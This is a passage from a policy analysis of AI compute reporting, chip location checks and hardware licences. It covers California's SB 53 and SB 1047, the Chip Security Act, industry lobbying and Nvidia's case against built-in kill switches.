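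The weak point of ping-based checks is the chip's secret key, which someone with physical access could potentially extract. Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each chip be identified by small physical differences in its hardware, which would leave no key to steal. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A stolen key mostly harms the regulator, who gets false locations, and doesn't by itself expose the owner's data.

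New hardware can create worse problems for owners. They can't patch a flaw in the circuits, and attackers can knock a licensing authority offline. If 100,000 chips had 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and owners renewed on the last day, about 1,100 chips would stop working for each day the authority was offline. Early renewal would help with outages. However, an attacker who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to anyone.

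### How many parties each measure touches

Compute reporting applies to few companies when the threshold is high. The 2024 proposal covered at most 15, and SB 27 targets five. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more companies, since Kumar and Manning expect 165 models to exceed it by the end of 2028. Stronger verification also involves cloud companies and auditors, and the developer's customers if traffic is recorded.

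Chip standards affect more owners than training compute monitoring does, though how many depends on what the standard requires the chip to do. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, and Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the US, so an American university could buy chips without being affected by either. But usage meters meant to verify training totals would have to go into almost all AI chips, including those owned by banks and hospitals, because any large stock of chips without meters could be used for undeclared training.

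| Measure | Known cost, and who pays | What leaves, and who receives it | Can anyone stop the chip? | New weakness | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported compute | 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies (2024 proposal), paid by developers | Totals and sometimes plans, to a regulator | No | A central file of company secrets | Large developers |
| Audited compute | $2 million a year for California's Justice Department under an early SB 53 draft (2025), with developers paying the auditors | Logs and samples of code or data, to auditors | No | Detailed logs worth stealing | Developers and cloud companies |
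| Compute verified against a company that may lie | About $130,000 to re-run 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run, plus a secure facility | Checkpoints, data and stored traffic, to a trusted facility | No | Model weights and customer data in one more place | Developers, cloud companies and customers |
| Location check in firmware | Under $1 million over several years for the software, and $12 million for BIS in 2026–2031 under the Chip Security Act | Chip identity and rough location, to the operator and regulator | No, unless someone adds a licence | An extracted key allows false replies | Buyers of exported chips |
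| New hardware function | 18 months to 4 years of development and 4 more to spread, paid for by chip makers and then buyers | Usage totals, to a regulator | Yes, if it includes licences | Flaws that nobody can patch | Almost every buyer of new chips |
| Physical inspection | Never more diverted chips found per dollar than ping-based checks in CSET's simulation (2026) | Serial numbers and whatever inspectors see | No | Outsiders inside the data centre | The sites inspected |

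### Is compute monitoring cheap and non-intrusive?

The claim is largely right for a self-reported compute total. The paperwork costs a large developer almost nothing, few companies have to do it, and it gives no one control of a chip. The main qualification is that reporting can reveal sensitive information. Giving a regulator the total in confidence is a modest intrusion, publishing it is a larger one, and six months of training plans are more sensitive than either.

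Monitoring remains cheap when someone has to verify the reports, but it becomes intrusive. The hypothetical audits of five companies would cost $12 million a year. If a hardware function slowed chips by 1%, Anthropic alone would lose $12 million worth of computing every eleven days. Even if the audits needed ten times as many people, they would probably still cost less than putting a new function into every AI chip. But to catch false reports, auditors and inspectors need access to logs, code and perhaps checkpoints, which are far more sensitive than anything a location check requires.

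Verified monitoring intrudes deeply on a few companies, while a usage meter built into chips would intrude less deeply on a very large number of chip owners. Verified monitoring seems easier to justify, because the companies it affects build the models that worry regulators and can afford to host auditors. A regulator has no reason to count the calculations of a hospital with a few hundred chips. This argument gets weaker as the compute threshold falls and verification reaches smaller developers, who have less money for audits and fewer staff to protect their secrets.

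The cheap firmware check shows that hardware measures aren't always expensive. For $1 million and perhaps a year's work, a regulator could learn roughly where many chips are, and CSET's results suggest that this is better value than sending inspectors. The published figures give little support for rejecting location checks on cost alone, at least when the check runs in firmware. A version that resists a determined attack on the chip's key still needs research, and the $1 million doesn't cover it.

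A location check is cheap partly because it collects so little. It can't replace a compute report because it collects no information about training. A usage meter on the chip could, but the chip's owner can tamper with the cheap kind. A regulator who trusts the owner not to interfere could instead ask for the company's job logs and learn more, because the logs show what each job was for. If the regulator doesn't trust the owner, the meter has to resist tampering, which requires new chips and a wait of at least five and a half years.

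Location checks could make compute reports cheaper to verify. Compute accounting works only if auditors know about all of a company's chips, and finding undeclared ones is among their harder jobs. A registry of chips that regularly transmit their location would give auditors a starting list. They would still have to find out what the listed chips were being used for and search for any unlisted ones.

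## Where companies push back

Companies mostly object to the measures that apply to them. Reporting and audit requirements apply to AI developers, customer checks to cloud providers, and design standards to chip makers. The changes each group won while legislators were writing the rules are often better evidence of its priorities than its public statements.

### How SB 53 became narrower

SB 53 followed a much tougher California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down a dangerous model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 (September 2025), the state could have fined a developer whose model caused serious harm up to 10% of the cost of its training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26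 FLOP run would cost $70 million, which would make the maximum fines $7 million and $21 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

SB 53 was lighter from the start, but legislators tightened it before later weakening it. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly third-party audits, which would have started in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee also added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups.

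In its analysis, the committee attributes the September amendments to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied against it.

| Provision | Before September 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
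| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |

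The earlier text would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" every year to keep up with the technology. The loss of that power got less attention than the audits but may matter as much. Covering less wealthy companies, or companies well behind the frontier, would still have required a new law, but the attorney general could have responded to Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure with a regulation. Now the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, in a report due by 1 January 2027, and legislators have to pass a bill such as AB 1.

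The higher revenue test is harder to explain as a concession to the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade association, said in a joint letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that they would support SB 53 only with amendments. Their first complaint was that the bill was based on the size of the developer instead of the risk of the model. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They could also quote the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Raising the revenue test to $500 million moved the bill further from what they had asked for. The companies that gained most were those with revenue between $100 million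 and $500 million.

The associations have a point about small developers, but their example undermines compute thresholds as much as revenue tests. DeepSeek's V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's, so dropping the revenue test would not have brought V3 under the law. The objection was also convenient for large companies, since a bill that burdened startups as well would have drawn more opposition, though this doesn't show that the associations were insincere.

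They also thought it excessive to send the state a summary of internal risks every three months, and feared that criminals or foreign governments would get hold of the summaries. They wanted developers to be free to redact trade secrets without explaining each redaction. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, since a company might otherwise pay $1 million for a paperwork error.

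The companies got part of what they asked for. The summaries are confidential, a developer can propose a different reasonable schedule, and a false statement made in good faith isn't a violation. But developers still have to describe and justify their redactions, and the September text had no 60-day grace period. None of the secrecy complaints in the letter was about compute figures, presumably because SB 53 doesn't require any. A law that did would probably draw stronger complaints about secrecy.

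This record doesn't make clear where the other big developers stood. The committee lists Anthropic as a supporter but doesn't name OpenAI, Google or Meta on either side. Large technology companies often leave opposition to their trade associations, so their absence doesn't mean they were neutral. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted safety practices similar to its own, but it didn't mention Meta.

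### What Anthropic supports and what it keeps secret

Anthropic gave up fairly little by supporting SB 53. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. It also argued that without a law, developers might feel pressure to cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with rivals. Anthropic described the approach as "trust but verify", although by then the bill no longer included the audits that would have provided most of the verification.

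Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which is better evidence that it accepts regulation based on compute. It has said that this threshold would affect it more than most of its rivals. That is plausible, because many Claude models probably fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, while a developer whose models already exceed 10^26 FLOP would see little change. Even so, the extra work might be modest, because Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models.

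Anthropic has also volunteered information that no law requires. It presented its September figures on AI-led research, oversight of agents and compute allocation as a way for the public to follow development inside AI companies. Publishing them weakens the argument that no developer can reveal how it uses compute. But percentages are easier to publish than totals, because a rival can't use them to work out how efficient a training method is.

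Anthropic was more guarded about the evidence behind a detailed outside review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR placed the equivalent of two or three full-time employees inside the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

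METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can do little to judge which figure is more likely. Anthropic told the evaluators it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

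METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Its staff had seen figures on training compute, but those figures may not have been among the redactions. The arrangement does show that Anthropic was willing to share sensitive data with an outside organisation but not with competitors. A regulator who collected compute figures in confidence would avoid most of the objection about competitors. Settling who decides what the public learns is harder. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, but a company would have less control over an auditor whose duties were set by law.

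A month after METR's report, Anthropic published its pre-training loss and the approximate compute of its models. Kaplan wrote that AI companies rarely share data like this and that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI. Developers may therefore object less to disclosure if their rivals have to disclose at the same time. A law could require this, at least within one country, but a foreign developer could still read the published figures without disclosing its own.

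### Reports and limits

Developers have more to lose from a limit on compute than from having to report it, because a limit changes what they can build. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed slowing down. Kaplan criticised the loss measure in Pachocki's proposal for common limits but welcomed the idea of shared measures. Anthropic's chief executive had called for developers to coordinate on pacing, and the company wrote that its allocation of compute would probably change if they did.

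Under these proposals, developers would set the terms themselves or agree them with their rivals, whereas under SB 27 a state agency would set them. A company could sincerely favour the proposals and still oppose the bill. It could argue that a state cap would restrict five companies but not their foreign rivals, or that officials would choose the wrong percentage. The bill is so new that these are predictions of what companies will argue.

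The best reply to the point about rivals is that if a developer that slows down loses ground to one that doesn't, a voluntary promise to slow down is also hard to keep. A law at least binds the five largest American developers together. This reply is weaker for competition from abroad, which no state law can restrict.

### Cloud providers and their customers

California also tried to give cloud providers a part in monitoring. SB 1047 would have required the operator of a computing cluster to assess whether a customer intended to use it to train a model covered by the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, penalties would have started at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. A customer who rented enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would have paid about $70 million in 2024, so a $50,000 fine would have been less than 0.1% of the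 rental price. The duty mainly threatened the provider's relationship with the customer. SB 53 does not include this duty.

Customer confidentiality is a weak objection to adding up chip-hours from invoices. But a hospital or a bank might reasonably object to software that infers from its power use or network traffic whether it is training a model. Judging what a customer *intends* to do, as SB 1047 would have required, would be even more awkward, because the provider would have to ask about unreleased products and some providers compete with their customers. Google, for example, both rents out chips and trains frontier models. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking the provider only for chip-hours and putting any further questions to the customer.

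The other worry is that customers will leave for foreign rivals. TechNet made a version of this argument in a statement on the Chip Security Act, warning that if other countries believe the United States is extending its control over infrastructure they run, they may move faster to require that data stay within their borders. TechNet argues that American cloud services and chips depend on foreign customers' trust, so security rules need to be targeted and workable in many kinds of data centre. Its prediction about how other countries would react would be hard to test before a rule takes effect.

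How much business a provider would lose depends on who else has to follow the rule. The customer-identification proposal of January 2024, which the US government never finalised, applied to US cloud companies. They had good reason to worry about it, because a foreign developer who didn't want to hand over names and payment details might have rented the same Nvidia chips from a provider based elsewhere. The US companies would have lost the sale, and the training might have gone ahead anyway.

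The November 2026 rule on remote access is different because it applies to advanced chips worldwide. A company with a Chinese parent can't avoid it by moving from an American provider to a Malaysian one with the same Nvidia chips. It would have to find a provider whose chips aren't covered by the American rules, break the rules, or rent less. The rule also allows a fair amount of business without a licence. Renting out 750 H100s, roughly the threshold, for a year at $1.80 an hour each would bring in about $12 million. Operators who had planned to build much larger data centres for such customers will lose more, but the rule is meant to prevent that business.

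A provider's interests can also differ from those of its trade association. A large American cloud company that already checks its customers might welcome a worldwide rule that forces smaller competitors to do the same, but a neocloud that grew by renting to anyone who could pay would not. This is an inference from their market positions, but it suggests that a broad rule may divide the industry, while a rule for American companies alone would unite it in opposition.

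### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia has made the most detailed public case against putting controls into chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, begins with the range of machines that use Nvidia's processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Nvidia argues that a remote kill switch would be a single point of failure, because anyone who took control of it could disable the machines that depend on the chip. Engineers normally use several layers of defence so that no single weakness can bring down a whole system. Nvidia compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

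The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* uses the Clipper Chip as its historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced this encryption device in 1993, and only one commercial phone ever included it. The chip encrypted calls and messages, but the government could obtain a copy of the key and decrypt them. The paper recounts that a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in the chip in 1994, although officials had repeatedly said it was secure.

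The comparison with the Clipper Chip fits an expiring licence fairly well, because an outside authority would hold a key that a thief could misuse, but it fits a location check badly. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper Chip existed to read private communications, whereas a location check that times a chip's reply gives no access to the chip's data and can't slow the chip, even if someone moves it to a forbidden country.

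Chip owners also already have a single point of failure. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a thief with its signing key could write firmware that disables them. The risk is smaller than with a licence because an owner can decline a firmware update, but a licence would still add to an existing dependence on the manufacturer.

In 2025, Nvidia did accept optional software that the user controls, such as "find my phone" features, which it distinguished from kill switches. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have used that distinction against Nvidia, since a location check in software could meet the same description. They may be stretching the distinction, because if the owner controls the software, a smuggler can switch it off. A location check is most useful for enforcement when turning it off has consequences, and then it is no longer entirely optional.

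According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers, and would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Nvidia will now require foreign neoclouds to accept tracking if they want to do business with it. The service doesn't disable chips, so Nvidia hasn't abandoned its objection to kill switches.

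### Is chip tracking feasible?

The chip industry's other main argument was that nobody had shown that location checks work at scale. In July 2025, several trade associations wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. Transformer reports that they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards first, which they hoped the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead. They also pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection, and that a company can use chips remotely without moving them.

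The industry took a harder line the following spring, when John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). He thought rushing such features into law could damage global trust in American chips.

Nvidia is a member of that association, but its engineers seem to have been more confident. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America, he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation. The CAIS Action Fund notes that Nvidia had separately described software-based location checks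 as "technically feasible to develop", and that working prototypes existed on H100 chips. The number of chips already on Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence than either statement.

The industry's complaint still has some force because location checks could be feasible without being secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argued that the checks would be unreliable and ineffective at scale, partly because adversaries might find ways to defeat them. The Act's supporters answer that the associations have set an impossible test, since nobody can prove a system works worldwide before deploying it. A trial in which a paid team tried to cheat the checks on a few thousand chips would do more to settle the question than either side's letters.

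The worry about cost looks weaker, at least for software. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the checks might need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above the estimate for the software alone. But a demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so much of the equipment may already exist. For data centres with no internet connection, the Act's supporters point out that the draft allows audits and certifications instead.

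Some companies want the requirement. GeoComply, which sells location verification, signed an industry letter supporting the Act. GeoComply might gain business from the law and Nvidia might lose some, so neither company is neutral.

### China's suspicion and the fear of other suppliers

Nvidia published its case against built-in controls soon after China's internet regulator questioned it about the H20. The United States had just allowed sales of that chip to China again. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that Nvidia denied the chip contained a backdoor. The Chip Security Act was then only a bill, but according to Transformer, it appeared to have fuelled China's concerns.

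Nvidia can cite this episode to argue that merely discussing tracking made a large customer suspicious. Supporters of a tracking requirement can reply that China made the accusation when no such requirement existed, so dropping the proposal might not have reassured it. A clear public description of what a location check does might reassure buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf. It would probably do less to reassure the Chinese government, which has its own reasons to want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

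Companies fear that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers such as Huawei. In 2025 Transformer judged that Huawei was still far behind its American competitors in quality and scale, though Chinese manufacturers reportedly aimed to triple their output of AI chips the next year. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If that is true, Huawei could not get everything it needed from Chinese factories and would have struggled to supply foreign buyers too. The fear becomes more reasonable as Chinese production grows.

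The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, argues that if the United States can't tell which chips reach China, it will have to restrict sales to whole regions where smuggling is common. The group says this would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers more than a location check would, whereas with checks in place, officials could approve larger sales to countries they trust. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that officials would relax the other restrictions, and Congress was preparing to add new ones at the same time.

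Privacy is the remaining concern. Supporters reply that the location data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. They also say that operators already collect more revealing data, such as the power use of each chip. This is a good answer to fears that the government would receive a live feed, but it is less reassuring to buyers who don't want an American company to hold the data either.

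### What the chip makers won and lost

The Chip Security Act changed in ways that suited the chip industry. A marked-up draft from July 2025, posted by the House Rules Committee, replaced a requirement that chips be "outfitted with" security mechanisms with one that they be "secured by" them. The new wording matters because an audit of a data centre can secure a chip without anyone building anything into it. The draft also gave the government a year instead of 180 days to start requiring exporters to report diverted chips. Both changes address complaints that the industry had made, but the draft doesn't show who asked for the changes, so it would be wrong to credit them to Nvidia or its association.

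The industry failed to stop the Act. Its position weakened when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed his account of smuggling. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he conceded that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). He blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain.

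On the same day, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times reported that bipartisan criticism of Huang, including over whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export law, helped push lawmakers to support the package.

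Location checks were probably not Nvidia's biggest worry by then. The centrepiece of the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation from sale to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A ban costs Nvidia sales directly, while a location check may protect its sales to other countries. Nvidia announced its compulsory tracking of foreign neoclouds three days before the hearing, perhaps to show that it could police its customers without new laws, though nothing on record confirms that motive.

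### Where resistance is likely to be strongest

The table separates what companies and legislators have done from forecasts of how hard companies would resist each measure. The forecasts are inferences, based on the assumption that companies resist most when a rule limits what they can build or sell, and least when they only have to report information they already have and it is kept confidential.

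| Measure | On record | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total given to a regulator in confidence | The EU requires it; trade associations feared leaks of other confidential reports under SB 53 | Weak |
| Published compute figures | Anthropic has released percentages and a broad range, but about half of notable models have no public compute figure | Moderate, and weaker if rivals must publish too |
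| Compulsory audits | California dropped them from SB 53; Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence | Strong, especially over what auditors may publish |
| State cap on research compute | OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed limits that developers would adopt themselves | Very strong among the developers covered |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | SB 1047's version never became law; the 2024 federal proposal lapsed | Strong if only American providers are covered, moderate otherwise |
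| Location checks in software | The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes a mandate; Nvidia will require its own service abroad | Falling, with disputes over methods and deadlines |
| Tamper-resistant usage meters | Nvidia objects to hardware controls in general | Strong among chip makers and foreign buyers |
| Licences that can stop a chip | Nvidia rejects kill switches outright; China has questioned it about backdoors | Very strong, and likely to include foreign governments |

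Of the measures expected to meet strong resistance, compute caps are the least certain to do so, because a developer might accept a cap that slowed its rivals equally. Strong resistance to licences is more certain, because Nvidia called the integrity of its hardware "nonnegotiable" and its foreign customers would share the objection. Even the main supporters of location checks say they don't want a kill switch.

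Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so they can hardly argue that giving auditors access is impossible. They are more likely to contest who chooses the auditors, whether the company can redact the report, and what happens if an auditor finds that a compute figure was wrong.
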